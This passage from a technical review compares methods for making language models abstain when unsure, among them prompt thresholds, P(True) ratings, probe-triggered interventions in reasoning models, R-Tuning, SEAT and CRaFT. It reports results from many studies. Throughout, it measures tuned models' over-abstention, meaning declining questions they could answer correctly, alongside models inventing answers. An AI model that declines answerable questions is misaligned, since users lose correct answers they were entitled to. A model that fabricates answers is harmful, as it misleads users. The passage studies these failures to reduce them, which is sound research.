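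When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line in place and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. Small changes in wording had much larger effects. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A plain permission to abstain, with no number, produced a rate of 55%.

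The added line also worked only slightly better than declining at random. At a threshold of 50%, Moon's averages imply that it removed about 0.8 correct answers for every wrong one, compared with 0.9 for random declining. The remaining answers were 82% correct but covered only 7% of the questions.

A model could fail to follow the threshold because it has no good estimate of its own accuracy. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt showed the model its earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Most could not apply the rule even when given the probability, although the result is less clear for two of the four model families, which also factored in their own assessment of the answer. The larger Qwen3-14B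 scored 0.46, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often it declined real questions.

These figures depend on how researchers count abstentions. Moon's grader, a language model, included replies that amounted to an abstention but didn't open with one. When the "I abstain" line was absent, nearly every abstention by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 took this form, so a search for set phrases would have found almost none. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise count a reply that expresses high uncertainty as an abstention.

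### A curve or a jump

A developer would like to make a model gradually more cautious by adjusting the wording of the instruction. In Moon's small models, changing the wording tended instead to cause abrupt shifts between answering and declining, and the wording was a poor guide to which would result. The open models Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Granite 3.3 8B did fall in between, declining 38% to 50% of questions with the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, but changing the stated threshold barely affected that rate.

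Across all the payoffs and prompts that Zong and colleagues tried with GPT-5 mini, more abstention went with fewer errors among the answers given, and the results lay close to a single curve. But the model did not adjust its abstention as the payoffs required. Under the original payoffs, it should answer when it is more than 70% confident. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 lifts that threshold above 99%, yet the hallucination rate stayed at about 52%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the hallucination rate to 22% and increased over-abstention from 10% to 32%, but a model that followed the payoffs would have stopped answering entirely.

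GPT-4o also responded to stated thresholds, but it was far too cautious. Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and fitted a curve to the model's choices. At a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer even when its confidence, measured from its answer probabilities, was 80%. The same prompt hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%.

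For some larger models, changing the prompt produces a usable curve on short factual questions. The developer has to find it by measuring each wording on the specific model. A prompt that says "75%" is not guaranteed to make the model apply a 75% threshold, so the developer should treat the number as a label for a setting. The prompt may also need retuning when the model changes, as Gemma's case suggests.

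### Asking the model to rate its own answer

Self-rating avoids part of this problem because the model only supplies a number, and ordinary software compares it with the threshold. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used version. The model proposes an answer, and a second prompt asks whether that answer is true. The probability the model gives to "true" is called P(True). Larger models gave better ratings, and the ratings improved further when the model saw several of its own answers before judging one. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were often poorly calibrated.

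Raw ratings are risky to use. In Moon's tests, answering whenever P(True) exceeded 75% scored worse than declining every question. Moon therefore used questions with known answers to convert each rating into the accuracy that models achieved at that rating. With a threshold of 50% on the corrected ratings, 46% of answers passed, and 71% of those were correct. This gave up about 0.4 correct answers per wrong answer removed, half as many as the "I abstain" line did.

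Most of that advantage probably came from answering more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, the answers selected by P(True) were only 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate, too small a difference to rule out chance. The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. When it was fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, it accepted 29% of answers and again scored worse than declining everything. In that direction, the method needed labelled questions like the ones it would face in use, so it loses some of the ease of using a prompt.

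Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the confidence that models stated in words, without first correcting that confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models listed improved but still scored below zero. Applying the threshold from outside the model fixed the decision about whether to answer, but the models' stated confidence was still too high.

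Older models gained less from instructions to answer only when certain. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and counted ratings of 3 or lower as abstentions. This did not consistently work better than the same prompt without a rating.

### Stepping in while a model reasons

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, so a developer can intervene during those steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, did this with five small open reasoning models on mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact. In one problem, the model had to evaluate an expression containing ⊗, an undefined symbol.

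Every run, including the baseline, began with a prompt that forbade extra assumptions and told the model to reply "I don't know" if the problem could not be solved. R1-Distill-Llama-8B still abstained correctly on only 16.9% of the unanswerable problems. It made up an answer to 27.8%, and on the other 55.3% it repeated its reasoning until it reached the length limit. In many of these runs, it had already written that information was missing.

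Liu and colleagues use a probe, trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, to decide when to intervene. As the model reasons, the probe uses the model's activations to estimate the chance that the problem is unanswerable. The method divides the reasoning into segments at natural breaks, such as the word "wait". At the end of each segment, it averages the estimates over all the tokens so far and intervenes if the average passes a set threshold.

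The intervention has two parts. A second, stricter instruction tells the model that "there are signs that this question may lack sufficient information" and orders it to stop and reply "I don't know" if any step depends on something missing. An early exit then cuts the reasoning short. The authors also tested each part alone on R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

| | Correct abstention | Made-up answer | Never finished | Accuracy on answerable problems |
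|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt only | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
| With early exit only | 26.1% | 33.4% | 40.5% | 62.3% |
| With second instruction only | 43.3% | 18.3% | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| With both | 60.9% | 15.7% | 23.4% | 60.9% |

The early exit alone made hallucination worse, because a model forced to finish often invented the missing condition. The instruction gave the model the option to abstain instead. Together they raised correct abstention by 44 points, more than the sum of their separate gains (26 and 9).

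About three-quarters of the improvement came from runs that would otherwise never have finished, which waste computing time but don't mislead anyone. Made-up answers fell by 12 percentage points, or about 34 of the 284 unanswerable problems. The model also gave about three fewer correct answers on the 284 answerable problems. This is a very good tradeoff, and the model used less than half as many tokens on the unanswerable problems.

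The other four models' correct abstention rates rose from between 21% and 54% to between 74% and 78%. Their accuracy on answerable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points. For Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the gain came from the second instruction, which raised correct abstention from 47.2% to 73.6% without the early exit. Adding the early exit raised it to 75.3%.

The title's claim that the models err "knowingly" rests on two kinds of evidence. First, the probe could usually tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning, though this does not show that the model used the information. Second, the authors interrupted failed runs and asked for an immediate answer. More than half of the runs that never finished produced "I don't know" at some point when interrupted. The authors then asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable.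 Most explanations were correct, but the question had already told the models that the problem was unanswerable, so they only had to find the reason.

A simpler trigger replaces the probe by pausing the model at each break, asking for its current answer, and stepping in if the reply is "I don't know". On R1-Distill-Llama-8B this reached 53.1% correct abstention, against 60.9% with the probe, but accuracy on answerable problems fell to 58.1%. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the gap was much wider, 41.6% against 73.9%. The ablation did not include the simplest alternative, putting the stricter instruction in the opening prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on choosing the right moment. The results also do not carry over directly to questions about facts the model does not know, because a model can find the flaw in these problems by reading the text.

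## Refusal-aware instruction tuning and its transfer to new domains

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually questions paired with the answers a developer wants. Ordinary fine-tuning always supplies a full answer, which may teach models to guess. Refusal-aware instruction tuning is meant to prevent this by including "I don't know" among the answers.

### How ordinary fine-tuning teaches guessing

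When a training example asks where an obscure village is, training pushes the model to produce the right county even if the model has never come across the village. By 2023 several researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, suspected that such examples also teach a habit of giving plausible answers without knowing the facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023. They classed a question as unknown if the model never got it right in 170 attempts, and built training sets with different shares of unknown questions. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. As it learned the unknown ones, it got worse at questions outside the training set. It always gave an answer, so every correct answer it lost became a false one. A simple formula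 fits the results:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *known* − 8.3 × *unknown*

Here *known* and *unknown* are the learned examples of each kind as a fraction of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. Training only on unknown questions lowered accuracy far more. On questions that the untuned model had reliably answered, accuracy dropped from 96% early in training to 56% at the end.

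Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling kinds of fact that were absent from the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming a company's founder. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown examples. Removing those examples also worked.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with answering everything, it lost about 0.19 correct answers for each wrong one it avoided. It would have lost 0.75 by declining at random. Further training no longer reduced the accuracy of its answers.

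These results come from one older model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what a model had learned about other individuals in pretraining. Mixing old facts back into the training data helped only partly.

Fine-tuning can also destroy a model's existing ability to abstain. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama3-8B-Instruct whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025 (it was Pope Francis's), long after the model's training data ended. The model replied that it had no information. After they fine-tuned it on an unrelated set of invented facts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. Another version, fine-tuned by training only a few added weights, named Ringo Starr. On a larger set of questions about made-up things, fully fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never abstained.

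SEAT, Shen and colleagues' method, freezes most of the model's weights (80% in the best setting). It also copies each training example, replaces the subject's name with an invented one, and penalises any change in the model's response to the copy. This discourages the model from applying a new fact to everyone with a similar name. The models learned the new facts almost perfectly and still abstained on at least 95% of the made-up questions. They also recalled 99% of the established facts in a separate test, so they were not declining everything. Llama abstained on 81% of the made-up questions with freezing alone, and on 63% with the altered copies alone.

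Another option is to edit the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) rewrites them to leave out claims outside the model's knowledge, but those claims are hard to identify reliably. In one failure shown in the paper, the method dropped the claim that a large language model processes and generates human language. Eight of the model's ten test answers referred to language models or language-processing models without the word "large", so the method did not count them as support. The rewritten answer also lost other claims that were within the model's knowledge.

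### How R-Tuning works

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had already turned relabelling into a general method. It starts with an untuned model and a set of questions with reference answers. One question might be "What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?", with the reference answer "physics".

1. The untuned model answers every training question once. Say it answers "music" to this one.
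2. A program compares each answer with the reference. "Music" is wrong, so the question goes into the uncertain set. Had the model answered "physics", it would have gone into the certain set.
3. The program writes the training text. It keeps the reference answer, "physics", and adds a line asking whether the model is sure, followed by "I am unsure". Questions in the certain set end with "I am sure".
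4. The model trains on all these texts once, learning to predict both the answers and the endings.

After training, the model answers a new question and then labels that answer sure or unsure. A developer can withhold the unsure answers or rank all the answers by confidence.

A replacement version trains the model to answer uncertain questions with one of 16 stock phrases instead of the reference answer. The model might learn to reply "It is not known" to the question about DuBridge. Several of these phrases make a false claim about the world. For example, the tuned model replied that it was impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died, although he died in Paris. The list also includes "I'm not sure", which would have been true.

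A third version, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions without using the reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the program measures how much the answers disagree:

*u* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of the ten attempts that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give a *u* of 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. If the model said "music" six times and "physics" four times, *u* would be 0.67. The program marks the half of the questions with the highest *u* as unsure. The training text still contains the reference answers, so a developer needs them for training even though the split does not.

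Each version mislabels some questions. The standard version checks only one answer per question, so it counts a lucky guess as knowledge, the problem that An and colleagues identified. R-Tuning-U marks a question as sure if the model repeats the same false answer ten times. It also marks half of the questions as sure regardless of how much the model knows. LLaMA-7B, one of the models tested, answered only 38% of questions correctly on one dataset. If it did about as well on the training questions, R-Tuning-U would wrongly label at least 12% of them as sure. Even so, R-Tuning-U ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the standard version in eight of 12 comparisons.

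Standard R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U also keep training the model on answers it does not know, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. Making only a single pass through the data probably limits the harm, since the model in their study learned such answers slowly.

### Inside and outside the training domains

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions in 31 domains. They trained the models on questions from 15 domains, then tested them on new questions from those 15 and on questions from the other 16. They split the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in the same way. They used the original LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B from 2023 and a smaller model with 3 billion parameters.

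The table covers the replacement version, for which the paper reports coverage. A question counts as known if the untuned model's single answer was right. The figures are calculated from the untuned model's accuracy on the questions the tuned model answered, so they measure only how well the tuned model selects questions to decline.

| Model and test | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Over-abstention | Correct answers given up per wrong answer removed | The same, declining at random |
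|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel, training domains | 44% | 20% | 16% | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel, new domains | 28% | 16% | 49% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, training domains | 44% | 16% | 17% | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, new domains | 30% | 14% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU, training domains | 10% | 8% | 85% | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU, new domains | 13% | 11% | 82% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
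| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, training domains | 43% | 32% | 43% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, new domains | 48% | 35% | 37% | 0.51 | 0.91 |

On ParaRel, both LLaMA models were still much better than chance at choosing which questions to answer in new domains, but they declined 40% to 49% of the questions they could have answered. Their hallucination rate fell slightly, so that measure alone would not reveal the unnecessary refusals. The 3-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate rose from 20% to 31%, and its over-abstention rose from 12% to 37%.

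Refusal-aware tuning leaves users with far fewer correct answers. In the new ParaRel domains, LLaMA-7B correctly answered about 20% of all questions after this tuning, compared with 34% before any tuning and 43% after ordinary fine-tuning.

On MMLU, LLaMA-13B chose which questions to decline about as well in new subjects as in the subjects it was trained on. LLaMA-7B did little better than declining at random in either group. It had little knowledge to detect, since it answered only 27% of the questions in the training subjects correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

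The questions in these "new domains" come from the same dataset as the training questions and have the same format. Zhang and colleagues also used three sets of unanswerable questions (for example, how long a Leogoteo, an invented animal, lives). The replacement version of LLaMA-7B declined at least 97% of each set, while the untuned model declined between 2% and 17%. But they tested no answerable questions alongside these, although one of the three datasets, SelfAware, includes 2,337 that would have served as a check. A model that declines 72% of the ParaRel questions in new domains may decline most questions that look unfamiliar, whether or not they have answers.

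### The claim of a general skill

Zhang and colleagues call abstention a "meta-skill" that does not depend on one task and improves with training on several. To support this, they trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning by average precision, which is calculated by ranking answers by confidence and averaging the accuracy above each possible cut-off.

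R-Tuning scored higher on HaluEval for all three models, by 1.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 1.0 for LLaMA-7B and 4.6 for LLaMA-13B. Across the six test sets and three model sizes, it scored higher in 12 of 18 comparisons. It scored lower on MMLU at every size, by nearly 10 points for LLaMA-7B.

These results show some transfer, but they do not test whether training on more tasks helps. That would require training one model on a single dataset and another on five, then comparing them on the same unseen questions. HaluEval is also fairly similar to the training data, since its questions come with a passage containing the relevant facts, as do those in HotpotQA, one of the five training sets. Average precision is also an imperfect measure of how well a model judges its own answers, because it rises when the model answers more questions correctly, even if that judgement is no better.

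### Using repeated answers as labels

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ten of the model's answers to decide whether it knew the answer to a question, where R-Tuning had used one. They built an "Idk" ("I don't know") dataset from TriviaQA for Llama-2-7b-chat, counting a question as known only if all ten answers were right. The training reply to a known question was one of the model's own correct answers, and the reply to any other question was a fixed sentence stating that the model did not know.

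They compared six ways of making the model abstain:

- The prompt simply permitted "I don't know".
- Supervised tuning trained the model directly on the Idk dataset.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it on pairs of replies, one better than the other. A correct answer beat "I don't know" on known questions, and "I don't know" beat a wrong answer on unknown ones.
- In best-of-ten, a separate scoring model, trained on similar pairs, picked the best of ten replies.
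- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, trained the model to produce replies that the scoring model rated highly.
- Relabelled tuning combined datasets made with different cut-offs and stated a confidence level in each prompt, so that a user could later choose how cautious the model should be.

They trained on TriviaQA and also tested on Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches.

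| Method | TriviaQA: correct answers, as a share of all questions | TriviaQA: hallucination rate | Natural Questions: correct answers, as a share of all questions | Natural Questions: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37% | 46% | 20% | 45% |
| Supervised tuning | 29% | 16% | 16% | 28% |
| DPO | 39% | 30% | 21% | 39% |
| Best-of-ten | 38% | 26% | 21% | 37% |
| PPO | 36% | 26% | 23% | 44% |
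| Relabelled tuning | 27% | 12% | 15% | 24% |

Some answers counted here as hallucinations were correct, because a question that the model gets right nine times in ten still counts as unknown.

Supervised tuning removed far more false answers than the prompt did, but it also removed many correct ones. DPO did better than the prompt on both measures in both datasets. The benefit of training was much smaller on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. Supervised tuning lowered the hallucination rate by 30 percentage points more than the prompt did on TriviaQA, but by only 16 points more on Natural Questions, and PPO's advantage over the prompt fell from 20 points to almost nothing.

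The study's main score obscures this because it counts both correct answers and abstentions on unknown questions. On Natural Questions, it rises from 61% with the prompt to 70% with supervised tuning. But 75% of those questions counted as unknown, so a model that always declined would score 75%, higher than any of the six methods. On TriviaQA, always declining would score 55%, well below best-of-ten's 79%.

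Cheng and colleagues also tested questions about invented entities. The prompt alone made the model decline 92% of them, and supervised tuning raised this to 98%. Such questions are evidently an easier test than real questions the model can't answer.

In their basic method, Yang, Chern and colleagues (*Alignment for Honesty*, 2023) also sampled ten answers to each question, but they used the opposite cut-off, counting a question as unknown only if all ten answers were wrong.

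One study trained Llama-2-13B-chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. One variant added the model's confidence, in words or as a percentage, to the answers for known questions. Another, called Multisample, used the model's ten answers to each question as separate training examples, with the wrong ones replaced by "I don't know". A question that the model gets right nine times in ten therefore produces nine examples with correct answers and one with an abstention.

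The table shows the share of questions that each version declined. "Missed" questions are those neither the original nor the tuned model got right, and "known" questions are those the original model got right. Non-AmbigQA is a subset of Natural Questions with unambiguous answers.

| Method | TriviaQA, missed | TriviaQA, known | Non-AmbigQA, missed | Non-AmbigQA, known | Questions about 2023 papers | Easy questions |
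|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 34% | 13% | 20% | 5% | 29% | 2% |
| Basic labels | 48% | 10% | 31% | 10% | 34% | 8% |
| Confidence in words | 59% | 11% | 51% | 14% | 80% | 4% |
| Multisample | 68% | 16% | 65% | 24% | 86% | 9% |

Multisample transferred best for avoiding false answers, but on Non-AmbigQA it declined nearly a quarter of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Stating confidence in words was more balanced, with an overall accuracy on Non-AmbigQA of 49.5%, compared with 49.6% for the original model.

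Yang and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 questions, about a quarter of which the model was unlikely to know. Its accuracy on the easy questions fell from 100% to 88%, while all the versions trained to abstain scored about 96%. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' account, in which training a model to answer questions it doesn't know also leads it to guess on questions it does know.

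### Later transfer tests

Early results were mixed. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reported that supervised training for honesty often generalised poorly in its experiments. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares R-Tuning with knowledge-weighted tuning on a newer small model, Llama 3.2-3B. Knowledge-weighted tuning samples five of the model's answers to each question and gives more weight in training to questions the model gets right more often. If all five answers are wrong, it adds an "I don't know" marker after the reference answer.

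Both methods let the model answer and then mark the answer as doubtful. The following comparison counts a marked answer as an abstention. The last column uses the accuracy of the knowledge-weighted model.

| Test set | Correct answers marked, R-Tuning | Correct answers marked, knowledge-weighted | Correct marked per wrong marked, R-Tuning | Correct marked per wrong marked, knowledge-weighted | The same, marking at random |
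|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (trained on) | 50% | 11% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| MedQA (trained on) | 75% | 22% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| SciQ (trained on) | 44% | 4% | 1.10 | 0.28 | 1.67 |
| RefuNQ (new) | 73% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| SelfAware (new) | 71% | 17% | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

R-Tuning marked over 70% of correct answers as doubtful on both new datasets. It did the same on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions it had trained on, so the problem is not mainly a failure of transfer. On MedQA and RefuNQ, it was only slightly better than marking answers at random.

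Knowledge-weighted tuning kept its advantage on the new datasets, partly by marking fewer answers. Its published figures imply that it left about 45% of wrong answers unmarked. R-Tuning left roughly 10% unmarked, assuming similar accuracy. The ratios therefore compare methods that differ in how readily they mark answers.

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, R-Tuning gave little protection. After learning new facts, models trained with it abstained on 0% to 19% of made-up questions, although Zhang and colleagues had reported near-perfect abstention on similar ones. The amount of training may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues made one pass through the data, while Shen and colleagues' models learned the new facts almost perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues found the most harm under that condition.

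### Self-knowledge or familiar patterns

A model can do well on all these tests by declining questions about obscure subjects, whether or not it can answer them. For example, questions about minor tennis players' birthplaces are hard for nearly every model. After training on enough of them paired with "I don't know", a model could learn to decline questions about minor athletes, including the few it could answer correctly. This would work well in the training domains and partly in new ones, where obscure names are also recognizable.

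Zhang and colleagues' own data make this a serious possibility. They asked GPT-3.5, a different model, each training question five times. In 13 of 15 combinations of dataset and model size, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions that R-Tuning had labelled uncertain. The labels therefore reflect general difficulty as well as one particular model's knowledge. Katie Kang and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Gekhman and colleagues, found that a fine-tuned model's reply to an unknown question resembles the replies given to unknown questions in its training data. This explains how abstention can carry over to new questions, but the model might be responding to its own lack of knowledge or just to an unusual name.

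Yang and colleagues argue that their models did not rely on a shortcut learned from TriviaQA, because the models also worked on three other datasets. Two of these datasets are weak evidence, because one contained only questions about scientific papers from 2023 and the other contained only questions whose answers the model very likely knew. A model could score well on both by declining anything about recent papers and answering everything else. Non-AmbigQA is a better test because it mixes known and unknown questions from one source, though a model could still separate them by general difficulty.

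Adding information to the prompt gives a more direct check. When *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* supplied a passage with the relevant facts, the share of correct answers marked as doubtful on HaluEval fell from 11% to 3.5%. The questions had not changed, so the marker depended on more than their topic and wording. However, a model could learn to leave the marker off any answer that comes with a passage, and this test does not show how it marks answers that rely on facts stored in its weights.

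Cheng and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations by training Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for other models.

| Labels from | Coverage on TriviaQA | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 35% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22% | 85% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 11% | 84% |

Llama trained on Baichuan's labels answered only 11% of questions and got 84% of those right. A model that answers so few should be able to choose the ones it is surest of and score much higher. Instead, Llama did about as well as the version trained on its own labels would have done with seven in ten of its answers withheld at random. This suggests that a model learns something from its own labels that it does not learn from another model's.

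The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the extra abstention, though. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the larger number of "I don't know" labels in the borrowed datasets, but those datasets also contained fewer examples of answering, which could have made the model worse at choosing whether to answer.

A cleaner test would give both training sets the same share of "I don't know" labels and then look at questions that only one of the two models can answer. Suppose Llama can answer 500 questions that Mistral cannot, and Mistral can answer another 500 that Llama cannot. If training on its own labels teaches Llama only which questions are generally difficult, it should decline both groups about equally often. If Llama learns to decline based on which questions it can answer, it should mostly answer the first 500 and decline the others.

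Even that result could come from patterns in the questions, for instance if Llama is better at sport questions and Mistral at film questions. The version of Llama trained on Mistral's labels controls for this. If it can reproduce Mistral's pattern, declining the sport questions and answering the film ones, then the wording of the questions is enough to predict which ones a model can answer. If Llama can learn its own pattern but not Mistral's, it must be using information about itself. Cheng and colleagues report only totals for the version trained on Mistral's labels, so their results don't show which questions each version declined.

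## Why tuned models decline questions they could answer

Tuning a model to say "I don't know" usually makes it decline some questions it used to answer correctly. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) blame this over-abstention on two conflicts in the training data. Their method, CRaFT, removes the examples they think cause the conflicts. They compare it with plain tuning, the version of R-Tuning that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know".

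### Two conflicts in the training data

The static conflict arises when two questions produce nearly the same activations but have opposite labels. For example, a model may know the birthplace of one minor tennis player but not of another. One training example teaches it to name a town and the other teaches it to abstain, and whatever it learns from one carries over to the other. The model probably tends to abstain on both because "I don't know" is the same phrase every time and is the target in four out of five examples in these training sets.

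To measure the conflict, Zhu and colleagues compared each "I don't know" example with the most similar example that kept its answer. They counted the pairs whose last-layer activations had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Such pairs were common under plain tuning and much rarer when they also selected examples by certainty. They did not check whether the tuned model declined the questions in these pairs.

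The dynamic conflict arises because the labels record which questions the model could answer before tuning, and tuning changes which ones it can answer. Halfway through, the model may be able to answer a question it first got wrong. The label for that question is still "I don't know", so further training teaches the model to decline a question it can answer.

As evidence, Zhu and colleagues briefly tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly. They then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the 5,175 questions where it had started below 50%, but on only 13% of the other 8,867. The 69% figure overstates the conflict, because it includes rises as small as 10% to 11%, which leave the model still not knowing the answer. The same pattern would also appear if tuning had made the model less sure of everything.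 On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, that share rose on only 12% of the questions that started below 50%.

*KARL* (2026) avoids outdated labels by re-estimating what the model knows throughout reinforcement learning.

### How CRaFT selects examples

CRaFT builds its training set in four steps:

1. It measures the model's correctness and certainty on every question. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability of the right option, and certainty is R-Tuning-U's measure of disagreement with the sign reversed, calculated from the probabilities of the four options. For open questions, the model answers ten times. Correctness is the share of right answers, and certainty is the average similarity between the answers.
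2. In a rehearsal run, it tunes a copy of the model on questions that the model already answers correctly and confidently. This teaches the copy almost no new facts, so changes in its correctness on other questions estimate how tuning itself will shift the model's knowledge.
3. It sorts questions by whether their correctness reaches a set threshold. Among those below it, CRaFT discards any whose correctness did not fall during rehearsal, because the model may be about to learn them.
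4. It keeps the most certain questions above the threshold with their answers, and the least certain ones below it with "I don't know". It then tunes the original model on this set.

Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital ten times out of ten. Its correctness is 0 but its certainty is at the maximum, so CRaFT ranks the question last for "I don't know" labels and probably drops it. CRaFT therefore mostly teaches a model to decline when its answers vary, and gives it little training on errors it repeats confidently.

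Zhu and colleagues justify using certainty by arguing that similar activations imply similar certainty but not similar correctness. Their proof is weak, because the probability of the right option also changes smoothly with the activations. A simpler reason to use certainty is that it depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on the facts.

### Results against plain tuning

The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, tuned on MMLU for the first two tests and on TriviaQA for the last two. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions. Zhu and colleagues published only the total shares of correct and wrong answers, so the rates for known and unknown questions are estimates based on the assumption that tuning's only effect was to replace some answers with abstentions.

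| Test | Method | Hallucination rate | Over-abstention | Correct answers given up per wrong answer removed | The same, declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Plain tuning | 65% | 4% | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| | CRaFT | 29% | 20% | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (new) | Plain tuning | 83% | 1% | 0.36 | 4.1 |
| | CRaFT | 65% | 8% | 0.96 | 4.1 |
| TriviaQA | Plain tuning | 40% | 32% | 1.07 | 2.0 |
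| | CRaFT | 33% | 35% | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| Natural Questions (new) | Plain tuning | 43% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| | CRaFT | 46% | 53% | 0.66 | 0.68 |

CRaFT made the model decline more questions on three of the four tests, although the paper presents it as a remedy for over-abstention. Across both models, CRaFT gave fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones than plain tuning in seven of eight comparisons. On Natural Questions, neither method did meaningfully better than declining questions at random. On the same test, a prompt that permitted "I don't know" lost only 0.44 correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided, without tuning.

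CRaFT still scores higher than plain tuning in the paper because the Truthful Helpfulness Score subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. The penalty equals the untuned model's ratio of correct to wrong answers, so declining at random scores zero. On MMLU the penalty is about 2, and CRaFT scores 34 while plain tuning scores 20. Plain tuning would score higher if the penalty were below 0.88.

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, helps explain the extra caution. It varied which known questions went into the training set for MMLU. With the questions the model was most likely to get right, the tuned model answered 50% of the test correctly and 7% wrongly. With a random selection, it answered 61% correctly and 21% wrongly. A model trained to answer only the questions it is most likely to get right apparently learns to decline the rest. CRaFT makes a similar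 selection, so part of its effect may come from a stricter threshold for answering rather than better labels.

The tuning procedure can matter more than the choice of examples. *GRAIT* repeated the TriviaQA comparison but trained only a small set of added weights, rather than all the model's weights as the original had. With plain tuning, 28% of answers were now wrong, up from 13% in the original, which was no better than declining at random. CRaFT did slightly better than plain tuning, with 1.2 percentage points more correct answers and 0.6 points fewer wrong ones.

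### The gray zone

An and colleagues looked for the same overlap with their probe, which reads the model's final-layer activations. They trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then sorted other questions into ten equal groups by distance from the probe's boundary between known and unknown. The probe's AUROC was below 0.6 in the nearest group and rose steadily with distance. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) An and colleagues call the region near the boundary the gray zone.

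GeoDe trains only on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary. Questions on the "known" side keep their answers, and those on the other side get "I don't know". The table compares this with other ways of choosing training examples for Qwen3-8B. The score is the harmonic mean of one measure for answering known questions and another for declining unknown ones, so a model that always declines scores zero.

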